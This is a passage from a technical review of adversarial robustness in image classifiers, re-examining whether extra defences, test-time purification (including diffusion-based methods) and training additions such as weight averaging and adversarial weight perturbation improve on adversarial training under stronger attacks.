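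**Mixup inference** blends 60% of each image with 40% of a randomly chosen image of another predicted class, and averages the network's scores over 15 such blends. Blending shrinks the original image and the perturbation by the same factor, so the perturbation is as large relative to the image as before. This weakens the argument that the method helps by shrinking the perturbation to 60% of its size.

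The base network had a robust accuracy of 42.5%, and the original paper reported about 57% for the combination under an adaptive attack. That attack ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. An average of failed perturbations seldom fools the network, so Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through all the blends at each step. This reduced the combination's robust accuracy to 43.9% after 50 steps. They expected more steps or restarts to lower it further but did not try them because the blending made each attack slow.

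**Asymmetrical adversarial training** trains one detector per class to accept clean images of its class and reject perturbed images of the others. In one version, the system predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score, but rejects the image if that score is too low. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to be robust, because it was simple and its designers had tested it with sensible attacks.

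The original attack was weak because its objective was to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, which it could do by raising every score together without changing the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class separately. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which they say is lower than for full adversarial training. They suggest that the detector for the true class also needs training on perturbed images, so that it still accepts them.

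The table compares each combination with its base network. All results are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. The base figure for k-winners-take-all comes from Tramèr and colleagues' discussion of ME-Net, which gives a result for the same architecture.

| Second defence | Base network | Combination, original attack | Combination, stronger attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 47–50% | 80% | 30% | −17 to −20 |
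| k-winners-take-all | over 40% | 50.0% | 0.16% | below −39 |
| ME-Net | over 40% | 50% | 32% | below −8 |
| Mixup inference | 42.5% | about 57% | 43.9% | +1.4 |
| Asymmetrical training | above 37% | 55% | 37% | negative |

Both re-evaluations share an author, Nicholas Carlini. However, the attacks are public, and Tramèr and colleagues report that the designers of every defence but one accepted their results, while the remaining team did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues also chose the defences before knowing how the attacks would turn out. They claim only that nobody had tested the underlying ideas well enough to show a benefit, not that the ideas are worthless.

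### The same ideas on ordinary networks

More evidence comes from networks without adversarial training. It can show whether a component gives any protection by itself, but not what it would add to an adversarially trained network.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences make a strong one. They tested three combinations:

- **Feature squeezing** compares the prediction on an image with those on a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the predictions differ too much.
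- **Specialists plus a generalist** combines a classifier for all classes with classifiers for subsets of classes that attacks often confuse.
- **Three detectors**, from unrelated papers, reject an image if any one of them considers it adversarial.

An attacker who knew the defence succeeded on every image tested against the first two. He and colleagues therefore compared the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations needed:

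| Defence | Dataset | No defence | Strongest component | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists plus generalist | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

Attacking any of the combinations required larger perturbations than attacking an undefended network, so they had some effect. But the three detectors together failed at an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.18, about a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

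The CIFAR-10 result for feature squeezing looks odd, because the combination was easier to defeat than colour reduction alone. An image that passes the combined check should usually fool the colour-reduced copy too, so the perturbation of about 0.6 that defeated the combination should often have been enough against colour reduction. The figure of 0.945 for colour reduction alone probably reflects a weak attack, which relied on finding images that happened to stay misclassified after colour reduction.

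He and colleagues attribute the small gains to transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Examples made to evade one of the three detectors also evaded a second in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair. Because the detectors missed some of the same examples, adding another often gave little extra protection.

Ensembles of classifiers did no better against the attacks of Tramèr and colleagues. One method, which trained several networks to disagree about the less likely classes, had a reported robust accuracy of 48.4% at a small perturbation budget of 0.01. The original attack had used only ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, and adding a different type of attack lowered it to zero. An ensemble of networks with different numerical precision kept 1.5% robust accuracy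 at a budget of 0.031. An ensemble that averages its members' scores is a single larger classifier, so PGD can attack it using its gradient.

A third ensemble, based on error-correcting codes, had a reported robust accuracy of 57% at 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure can't be right, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier would then give every image the same answer, which can be right for only one of the ten classes. The reported figures were too high because a numerically unstable calculation ruined the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues removed that calculation and used a stronger attack, which lowered accuracy at 0.031 to under 5%.

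**Random transformations** of the input protected ordinary networks only against attackers who didn't average over the randomness. One ImageNet defence resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to attack it over many random choices, which its designers had called computationally impossible. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. EOT, BPDA or both also reduced accuracy to 0% for defences that used random cropping, JPEG compression or rebuilding the image from patches of clean images.

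### When the attacker has limited access

Everything so far assumes an attacker who knows the network's weights and the defence. Many real attackers know less, and a second defence is easier to justify against them. A hidden or random component can make a perturbation prepared on another model less effective, and it makes the system harder to copy. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks relying only on the model's outputs do poorly against randomised defences, and Mahmood and colleagues cite evidence that even a little Gaussian noise may stop such attacks.

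*DEEPSEC*, a 2019 platform by Ling and colleagues, compared defences on a large scale. Its project page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks and 13 defences. The study found that an ensemble of defences did not improve overall protection but raised the lower bound on the effectiveness of individual defences. That would be a modest argument for combining several defences when a user doesn't know which one is weak.

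*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) objects that DEEPSEC computed its perturbations on undefended networks and then tested them on defended ones. Its results therefore apply only to attackers who never interact with the defence. DEEPSEC also averaged over attacks, while a real attacker would choose the best one. A defence that stops nine attacks and always fails against a tenth scores 90% on average, but an attacker who uses the tenth will always succeed.

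Carlini also found errors in the study's attacks and adversarial training. The study mixed clean images into the training, used a small network and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. It then ranked a weaker form of adversarial training above the PGD version, contrary to earlier results. It also reported no error margins. When Carlini ran one of the study's attacks 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so two runs could easily differ by more than ten points by chance. The finding on ensembles is therefore weak evidence either way.

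Mahmood and colleagues ran a more demanding test of attackers with limited access. Their strongest attacker has the training images but not the network's weights. It submits those images to the defended system, trains a copy on the answers, and then attacks the copy, hoping that the same perturbations will fool the original. The team tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, and compared each with an undefended network.

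Seven of the nine gained less than 25 points on each dataset, whichever attack they faced. On CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all, the codes ensemble and the ensemble trained to disagree were mostly no better than having no defence. The exceptions on CIFAR-10 were two defences that reject suspicious images:

- **Buffer Zones** gives differently transformed copies of an image to several classifiers and rejects it unless they all agree. With eight classifiers, it gained 66.7 points against the most effective attack but lost 17 points of clean accuracy.
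- **The Odds are Odd** checks how much a network's scores change when it adds noise to the image. It gained 31.9 points against the same attack on CIFAR-10, but its average gain on Fashion-MNIST was only 2.3 points.

Rejection helps against this attacker because a rejected image comes back without a class label, so the attacker can't use it to train the copy. But the protection depends on what the attacker knows. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked The Odds are Odd with full access, they fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the perturbed images.

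Mahmood and colleagues left out adversarial training to isolate the effect of each defence. The gains would probably be smaller on an adversarially trained network, which already resists transferred attacks well. In the original TRADES experiments, perturbations computed on an ordinary network lowered the β = 1 network's accuracy by only about one percentage point. A second defence could have recovered at most that point, far less than the clean accuracy lost with Buffer Zones. Perturbations computed on another adversarially trained network lowered accuracy more, so a second defence could recover more against them.

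A second layer is therefore most plausibly useful where attackers can only query the system, and where the layer reduces clean accuracy only slightly and does not weaken the base network's robustness to a fully informed attacker. Detection may be the best candidate. The attack that defeated the detector from The Odds are Odd makes an image's scores match those of a clean image from another class, and Tramèr and colleagues note that this is hard to do on adversarially trained networks. They leave open how well the detector would work on such a network.

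All these tests date from 2017 to 2020 and used adversarially trained networks with about 40% to 50% robust accuracy. They can't establish how the same components would affect the best current networks, which have about 75%. Showing a gain on those networks would require the same comparison with the base network, under an attack designed for the network and added component together.

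## Do defences that adjust the input or the model at test time help?

Defences that adjust the image or the network during classification have generally failed to make strong adversarially trained networks more robust when other researchers attacked the whole system. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine of them on CIFAR-10. Five used a base network that was already robust. Adding the defence lowered robust accuracy by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points in four of these cases and left it unchanged in the fifth. Tests of diffusion-based purification, a newer method of this type, suggest the same, although researchers still disagree about how to attack it.

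### Input purification and model adaptation

An ordinary network applies the same computation to every image. A test-time defence adds a step that depends on the image, usually a small optimisation. This step can change the image before the network classifies it (input purification) or change the network's weights or internal signals (model adaptation).

The anti-adversary layer, which Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, is an input purification method. It runs PGD in reverse, looking for a perturbation that makes the network more confident:

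1. Classify the image with the base network and note the predicted class.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for that class with respect to the image.
3. Move every pixel value by 0.15 in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once.
5. Classify the changed image and return the result.

Each step moves a pixel value by about 38 levels out of 255, much further than the attacker's 8.

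The two-input classifier from the earlier sections has a score of 1.386 and gives the correct class a probability of 0.8. The layer raises each input by a total of 0.3, so the score rises by 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 and the probability reaches 0.970. If an attacker first lowers both inputs by 0.1, the probability after the layer is still 0.942. But the layer doesn't change the budget at which the decision flips. If the attacker lowers both inputs by 0.2, the score is −0.014 before the layer acts, and the layer then lowers it to −2.114, which makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer.

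Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a form of model adaptation called SODEF. It inserts an ordinary differential equation (ODE), a rule for how quantities change over time, near the end of the network:

1. The base network, without its last layer, turns the image into a list of numbers, the features z(0).
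2. A small trained network f sets the speed and direction in which the features move: dz/dt = f(z).
3. A numerical solver follows this movement from time 0 to time T, usually 5.
4. A final linear layer turns z(T) into class scores.

Training pushes the features of each image towards a stable equilibrium, a point to which nearby features return. An equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives of f has a negative real part. Checking eigenvalues during training would take too long, so Kang and colleagues use a simpler condition that guarantees this. They penalise the matrix unless each diagonal entry is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. They also prove that f can't make almost every feature point a stable equilibrium if the features fill a continuous region, so training aims only to bring features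 close to a stable equilibrium.

Suppose there is a single feature, its sign decides the class, and it moves according to dz/dt = z − z³. The stable equilibria are +1 and −1. A feature that starts at 0.3 is at 0.9998 by time 5, and one that an attacker has lowered to 0.1 is at 0.998. The ODE has shrunk the perturbation from 0.2 to 0.002. But a feature that the attacker has lowered to −0.1 ends at −0.998, close to the wrong equilibrium. No feature ever crosses zero, so in this example every decision stays the same. The gradient does change: at 0.3, it is about 600 times smaller than without the ODE. (With many features, an ODE can also move the decision boundary, for better or worse.)

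### Nine defences under stronger attacks

Croce and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of each defence. They also measured how much longer classification takes with the defence than with the base network alone. These are the five defences with a robust base network, all at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Base network | Gain | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
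| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | −1.7 | 2× |
| HD | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | −2.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 0.0 | 8× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | −5.5 | 40× |
| Contrastive purification | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | −1.0 | 407× |

SODEF is the only model adaptation method in the table. The other four purify the input.

**HD**, by Wu and colleagues, changes the image by at most 8/255 to raise the loss summed over all classes, which makes the network less certain. The idea is that wrong decisions are easier to change than right ones. When Croce and colleagues tested it on three robust networks, it lowered robust accuracy on one from 63.0% to 61.0% and made almost no difference on the other two (59.2% with and without it, and 45.0% against 45.2%). Perturbations computed on the base networks alone would have suggested gains of 2.9, 6.3 and 9.1 points.

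**AID-purifier**, by Hwang and colleagues, trains a second network to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, then adjusts each image until that network classifies it as clean. On CIFAR-100 it lowered robust accuracy from 23.3% to 18.2%. On SVHN, at a budget of 12/255, it seemed to help, raising robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, although a longer attack reduced this to 25.0%. But the SVHN base network was unusually weak for an adversarially trained one, since Croce and colleagues obtained more than 40% with standard adversarial training and no purifier.

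Contrastive purification, by Mao and colleagues, makes randomly altered copies of an image and adjusts the image until the copies resemble each other more than they resemble other images. The released code takes those other images from the batch under attack. Croce and colleagues had to reduce the batch from 512 images to 50 to fit their hardware, which may have weakened the defence. In a separate version, they hid the comparison images from the attacker, and the defence did no better than its base network, even against perturbations computed on the base network alone.

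The other four defences used base networks with little or no robustness:

| Defence | Kind | Reported | Re-tested | Base network | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop control (budget 2/255) | Model adaptation | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Online purification | Input purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | Input purification | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| ADP | Input purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

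Croce and colleagues got the 34.5% for closed-loop control when they reproduced the original test. Chen and colleagues had claimed about 50% in the original paper.

All four defences improved on their base networks, but only ADP, by Yoon and colleagues, improved by much. These gains don't show how much the same component would add to a robust network. ADP adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, which makes it a forerunner of diffusion purification. Its robust accuracy of 33.7% is still well below what adversarial training achieves without extra computation at test time.

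The most effective attack differed between defences. Online purification, for example, adjusts the image in several steps, and the successful attack averaged the gradients over the intermediate images rather than using only the last. Shi and colleagues, who designed the defence, had often found a one-step attack stronger than PGD, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

Croce and colleagues still consider test-time defences promising, partly because the extra computation might burden an attacker more than the defender, but none of the nine defences provides much support for that optimism yet.

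### Why the first test of the neural ODE was misleading

Kang and colleagues attached SODEF to a TRADES network with a clean accuracy of 85.48%. Clean accuracy fell only to 85.18%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.69% to 57.76%. Their individual results already contained a warning:

| Attack | TRADES alone | TRADES with SODEF |
|---|---|---|
| Improved PGD, cross-entropy loss | 56.08% | 70.90% |
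| Improved PGD, score-difference loss | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 59.12% | 62.21% |

Of the four attacks, Square Attack was the weakest against TRADES alone but the strongest against TRADES combined with the ODE. The gradient attacks were much less effective against the combination, which suggests that the ODE may have made the gradients less useful.

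One response is to compute perturbations on the TRADES network, where gradients work well, and apply them to the combination. Croce and colleagues did this with AutoAttack's perturbations and measured 60.9% robust accuracy on 1,000 images, compared with 53.9% for TRADES alone. The apparent seven-point gain came from the way AutoAttack saves its results.

AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool a network or when the network already misclassifies that image. TRADES resists attack on 53.9% of images and misclassifies roughly another 15% without any attack, so only about a third of the replayed images were perturbed, and the test largely measured accuracy on clean images. AutoAttack also stops increasing the loss once the prediction is wrong. Many of its perturbations therefore only just fool TRADES, and a slight change to the network can make them fail.

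Croce and colleagues then attacked every image for 100 steps with each of three losses, kept the perturbations with the highest loss, and replayed those whether or not they had fooled TRADES. Robust accuracy fell to 52.2%. The same pattern appeared at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where TRADES alone had 59.1%, the first replay gave 66.8% and the second gave 58.2%. A larger base network had 66.56% alone and a reported 71.28% with SODEF, but the combined attacks reduced the SODEF figure to 64.20%.

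That explains the misleading replay, but not the 57.76% robust accuracy that Kang and colleagues obtained by running AutoAttack directly on the combination. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) traced this figure to the gradient calculation. The original attack used the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second differential equation. This saves memory because it avoids storing every step of the solver, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate. When Lee and Kim calculated the gradient through the solver's actual steps and ran AutoAttack again, robust accuracy fell to 49.28%, more than four points below TRADES alone.

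Kang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 are suspect for the same reason. With a non-robust base network, running the ODE to time 8 instead of time 6 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 4.33% to 78.80%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Vanishing gradients could produce a jump like this, since each extra unit of time in the one-feature example divides the gradient by about seven. Kang and colleagues mention gradient masking as a possible reason why perturbations from another network lowered SODEF's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.59% to 34%.

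### What the anti-adversary layer can do

The claims for and against the anti-adversary layer concern different attackers. All figures below are for the same type of base network, adversarially trained with extra images, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Information the attack uses | Attack | Base network | With the layer | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores | Square Attack | 66.2% | 80.7% | Alfarra and colleagues |
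| Gradients and scores | AutoAttack | 60.53% | 79.21% | Alfarra and colleagues |
| Predicted labels only | RayS, 10,000 queries | 66.6% | 66.6% | Croce and colleagues |
| Base network's weights | PGD, replayed | 63.7% | 63.7% | Croce and colleagues |

The rise from 66.2% to 80.7% was measured against a black-box attack, in which the attacker can submit images and read the scores but can't inspect the network. Square Attack uses these scores to guide its search, but the layer raises confidence almost everywhere, so the scores are of little help. The layer gave no protection against RayS, which uses only changes in the predicted label.

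RayS is also a black-box attack, but it needs only the predicted label, which is less information than the scores Square Attack uses. An attacker who can read the scores can also read the label, and so can get round the layer by switching to RayS.

The layer does give some protection against attackers who rely on scores. On an ordinary network, it raised accuracy under one score-based attack with 10,000 queries from 4.8% to 72.7%. Alfarra and colleagues also prove, under smoothness assumptions, that a simple score-based attack needs more queries to succeed, which could matter for a service that limits how often a user can submit images. The layer needs no retraining and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. In their comparison, a defence that adds a little random noise to the input cut the same robust network's clean accuracy from 88.25% to 70.03% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from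 60.53% to 27.04%.

They also acknowledge that, in the worst case, any perturbation that fools the base network also fools the combination, as the two-input example shows. They describe the base network's robust accuracy as a lower bound on that of the combination. Because the layer almost never changes a decision, this accuracy is also an upper bound, and the gain against a fully informed attacker is zero.

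### How diffusion-based purification works

The diffusion models that generate synthetic training images can also clean an image before classification. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a method called DiffPure:

1. Take the image x, which may carry a perturbation.
2. Mix it with random Gaussian noise ϵ: x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ϵ. The chosen time t* determines α and therefore the amount of noise.
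3. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps, each with some fresh randomness.
4. Classify the result with any existing classifier.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. That is about 41 levels out of 255, or about five times the attacker's limit of 8. The noise has to disrupt the perturbation without removing the object that the classifier needs to recognise.

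Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise reduces the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images. This supports the method, but it doesn't show that any particular image is safe. Their second theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound is never smaller than the original perturbation, so it can't establish that purification brings an image closer to its clean version. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) objects that the perturbation remains in the noisy image and can reappear after purification.

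In the first results, DiffPure with an ordinary classifier had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 87.50% and 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size without extra data. The DiffPure paper also reported good results against several types of perturbation, since the purifier doesn't have to be trained against a particular attack.

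Randomness accounted for much of the result. When Nie and colleagues removed the noise deterministically with the same diffusion model, robust accuracy was only 39.86%. They suggested that randomness makes the defence harder to attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) contrasts a view based on randomness with the common explanation that noise removes the perturbation. The distinction matters for testing because an attacker can average over randomness but can't recover a perturbation that the noise has removed.

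### Re-evaluations since 2023

An attacker needs the gradient through the whole purification process, but storing every denoising step takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to avoid storing them all. Lee and Kim instead used a surrogate process, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the ordinary gradient calculation fits in memory. Their attack ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws. They tested it on 512 CIFAR-10 images, with an ordinary classifier behind the purifier.

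| Purifier | Earlier type of attack | PGD with surrogate or direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.38% (PGD, adjoint method) | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% (BPDA) | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% (BPDA) | 33.48% |

The ADP result almost matches the 33.7% from Croce and colleagues. For DiffPure, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a figure of 45.83% from another re-evaluation.

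AutoAttack was a poor test even with the better gradients, leaving DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy, almost 17 points more than PGD did. *DiffAttack* (2023) says automated attacks are weak against these defences because of vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) adopts Lee and Kim's procedure for this reason.

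A purifier can improve clean accuracy while reducing robustness. GDMP, for example, guides the denoising so that the result stays close to the input. Without guidance, it had 87.70% clean and 38.44% robust accuracy. Guidance based on structural similarity raised clean accuracy to 93.75% but lowered robust accuracy to 6.88%, presumably because staying close to the input also preserves the perturbation.

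### Purifying images for an adversarially trained classifier

Nie and colleagues also placed DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier and reported that the combination was more robust than either part alone. That result relied on AutoAttack and the adjoint method. Lee and Kim repeated the idea with their stronger attack:

| Classifier | No purification | 100 noise steps | 200 noise steps |
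|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
| Gowal and colleagues' 2021 network | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

The second classifier lost 10.8 points with 100 noise steps and 16.1 points with 200. The smaller loss of 1.3 points for TRADES is uncertain because the five runs had a standard deviation of about one point.

The base networks were also tested with a weaker attack, 20 steps of PGD. Under AutoAttack, the released TRADES network has about 53% robust accuracy, so TRADES with 100 noise steps seems to roughly match it rather than do worse. The other classifier has 66.10% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on its own, still almost eight points above the 58.24% with purification.

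With 200 noise steps, the choice of classifier made little difference. Lee and Kim measured 50.43% for an ordinary classifier, 51.52% for TRADES and 52.97% for the stronger network. Purification seems to have replaced the base network's robustness with its own, lower robustness. One likely reason is that the purifier, like other input transformations, produces images that don't match the training images, since its random reconstructions can differ from the original by much more than 8/255.

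The test used only five denoising steps, which may favour the attacker, since Lee and Kim found elsewhere that more steps can make purification more robust. A full-length purifier might lose less, but the gap for the stronger network is large.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Better purifiers have narrowed the gap with adversarial training. Lee and Kim's own purifier processes each image eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and averages ten runs. On CIFAR-10 it reached 55.82% robust accuracy with an ordinary classifier, nine points above DiffPure but ten below an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, it reached 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for adversarial training, although the attack on the purifier ran for only 20 steps.

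New methods continue to appear, and their tests have improved. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) reports results under BPDA, PGD with averaged gradients and AutoAttack. *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim in using surrogate gradients, 20 random draws per step and 512 images. At that sample size, a robust accuracy near 55% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so a small lead over an earlier method is weak evidence of improvement unless both were tested on the same images.

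*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* acknowledges that there is no settled way to count errors in a randomised defence. An image tested only once can be counted as robust even if an attacker would soon get an error by resubmitting it.

*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how low a stricter estimate of robustness can be. It attacked a diffusion purifier for 100 steps at 8/255 on 64 images that the system had classified correctly. By a worst-case measure, only nine of them (14.1%) remained robust, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 25%. Even for so few images, the attack took two days on two data-centre GPUs, and an earlier attempt with a different attack had used about 2,000 GPU hours. Needing this much computation makes it hard for outsiders to check a new purifier, and a high reported robust accuracy may partly reflect how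 little computation was available for the attack.

Purification can also cause errors that don't show up on the usual clean test images. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) finds that it lowers accuracy on images with altered colours. Classifiers often train on such variations, but the diffusion model may not, so purification can damage an image that the classifier would have recognised. Nie and colleagues had already listed sensitivity to colour as a limitation, and said the method was too slow for real-time use.

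Using the diffusion model during training avoids the delay at classification, which is the reason *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* gives for doing so. Results so far also favour this approach on robustness. With the WRN-70-16 architecture, Lee and Kim's purifier reached 56.88% accuracy under their attack, while the network that Wang and colleagues trained on 50 million synthetic images reached 70.69% under AutoAttack.

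## Which additions to adversarial training have brought gains that survived testing?

The additions whose gains have held up under testing are mostly changes to the training procedure and small, fixed changes to a finished network. On CIFAR-10 they raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about half a point to three points, far less than the gains first claimed for many of the failed defences in the previous two sections. Combining several additions brings less than the sum of their separate gains, and with TRADES it can bring less than using one alone.

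These gains are easier to believe because the trained model is usually an ordinary network with deterministic outputs and usable gradients, the kind that AutoAttack tests most reliably. The same attack also works on networks trained with and without the addition. If it misses some harmful perturbations, it probably misses a similar share on both, so much of the error cancels when their robust accuracies are compared. There are exceptions, such as MART, which changes only the training loss but tends to mask gradients.

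### Weight averaging

Each training update moves the weights partly in response to whichever images happen to be in the batch. Weight averaging evens this out by keeping a second copy of the weights, θ′, which follows the first slowly:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

Training updates θ as usual, but θ′ classifies the test images. With τ = 0.999, θ′ averages over roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about ten passes through CIFAR-10 with 512 images per batch. Averaging needs no extra attacks or gradients, so it adds very little computation.

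Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, tested weight averaging on TRADES. Wu (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, tested it on both TRADES and plain adversarial training. All the results are for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Both papers used AutoAttack, and Rebuffi and colleagues also used MultiTargeted.

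| Base network | Tested by | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ResNet-18 | Wu | 48.81% | 49.93% | +1.1 |
| Plain, WRN-34-10 | Wu | 52.12% | 53.97% | +1.9 |
| TRADES, ResNet-18 | Wu | 50.10% | 51.10% | +1.0 |
| TRADES, WRN-28-10 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 53.66% | 54.44% | +0.8 |

In Wu's tests, the addition raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points for the plain ResNet-18 but lowered it by 1.2 points for TRADES and 1.7 points for the larger plain network.

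Rebuffi and colleagues explain the gain as a form of ensembling that takes little compute. If a network's outputs change roughly linearly with its weights, averaging the weights of many snapshots gives about the same result as averaging their predictions. The snapshots need to be about equally good but make different mistakes. In one run, three snapshots had similar robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not.

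Robust overfitting limits this benefit because the average includes later snapshots, which are worse. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore combined weight averaging with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and prevented robust overfitting in their runs. CutMix alone lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES from 53.66% to about 52.5%, but adding weight averaging raised it to 57.50%, 3.8 points above TRADES without either change. The two changes achieved more together than their separate effects would suggest, which is rare. Rice and colleagues didn't average the weights, which may explain why they found that similar augmentations did not improve on early stopping.

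Ensembling doesn't explain every result. Weight averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74% without any data augmentation, not even random crops. A network trained that way should overfit badly, so if ensembling were the full explanation, the gain should have been small.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) starts from the observation that robust overfitting coincides with a sharp loss surface. Late in a training run of 200 passes through CIFAR-10, a small change to a network's weights raised the loss under attack much more than it had before overfitting began.

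Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) looks for weights that still work when slightly altered:

minimise over w: the maximum over small v of ρ(w + v)

Here ρ is the usual adversarial training loss, w the weights and v a shift in the weights. Each update has four steps:

1. Attack the images in the batch with PGD as usual.
2. Shift the weights by one gradient step in the direction that most raises the loss on those images. In each layer, the shift is at most 0.5% of the length of the layer's weight vector.
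3. Compute the training gradient at the shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift and apply that gradient to the original weights.

Suppose the loss is 0.40 at one set of weights and 0.45 at another, and the worst permitted shifts in the weights raise these losses to 0.60 and 0.47. The first set is better under plain adversarial training, but the second is better under AWP because its loss is lower after the shift.

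As in VAT, a shift in the worst direction has far more effect than a random one. Random shifts flattened the loss surface only when they were more than 100 times as large, and at that size they made the network hard to train.

The original tests on CIFAR-10 gave these results under AutoAttack:

| Base network | Clean / robust before | Clean / robust with AWP | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, WRN-34-10 | 86.07% / 52.60% | 85.57% / 54.04% | +1.4 |
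| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 84.65% / 53.08% | 85.36% / 56.17% | +3.1 |
| MART, WRN-34-10 | 84.17% / 51.10% | 84.43% / 54.23% | +3.1 |
| Robust self-training, WRN-28-10 | 89.69% / 59.53% | 88.25% / 60.05% | +0.5 |

The gain for TRADES is probably somewhat overstated, because the released TRADES network, which scored 53.08% on the leaderboard, used weaker weight decay than the AWP network. With the stronger weight decay, *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* measured about 53.8% for the same architecture, which would reduce the gain to about 2.3 points.

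*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes most of AWP's gain to a reduction in robust overfitting. It also found that large weight perturbations reduce robustness, because the network has to use capacity to resist them. The original results fit the overfitting explanation. On a small network under 20 steps of PGD, AWP raised accuracy at the end of training by about ten points, from 44.44% to 54.73%. In a run with half the perturbation size, it raised the best accuracy reached at any point by only 2.6 points. The gain was also smallest for robust self-training, where half a million extra images had already reduced overfitting.

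In Wu's independent test, adding AWP to weight averaging brought smaller gains: 0.8 points for plain adversarial training on ResNet-18 and 1.0 on WRN-34-10, but only 0.15 for TRADES. AWP lengthened training by about 13%, compared with the 8% given in the original paper.

### Softened labels, and all three together

Adversarial training normally uses hard labels, which give the true class a probability of 1 even on the attacked image. Pang and colleagues argue that the true probabilities change slightly within the attack budget. If so, a softer target may be more accurate.

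Such targets can come from a second network, the teacher. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) finds that soft labels from an already trained robust teacher can curb robust overfitting without weight averaging. Wu's method, annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), avoids training a separate teacher by using the averaged weights θ′ of the network in training. For each image it does the following:

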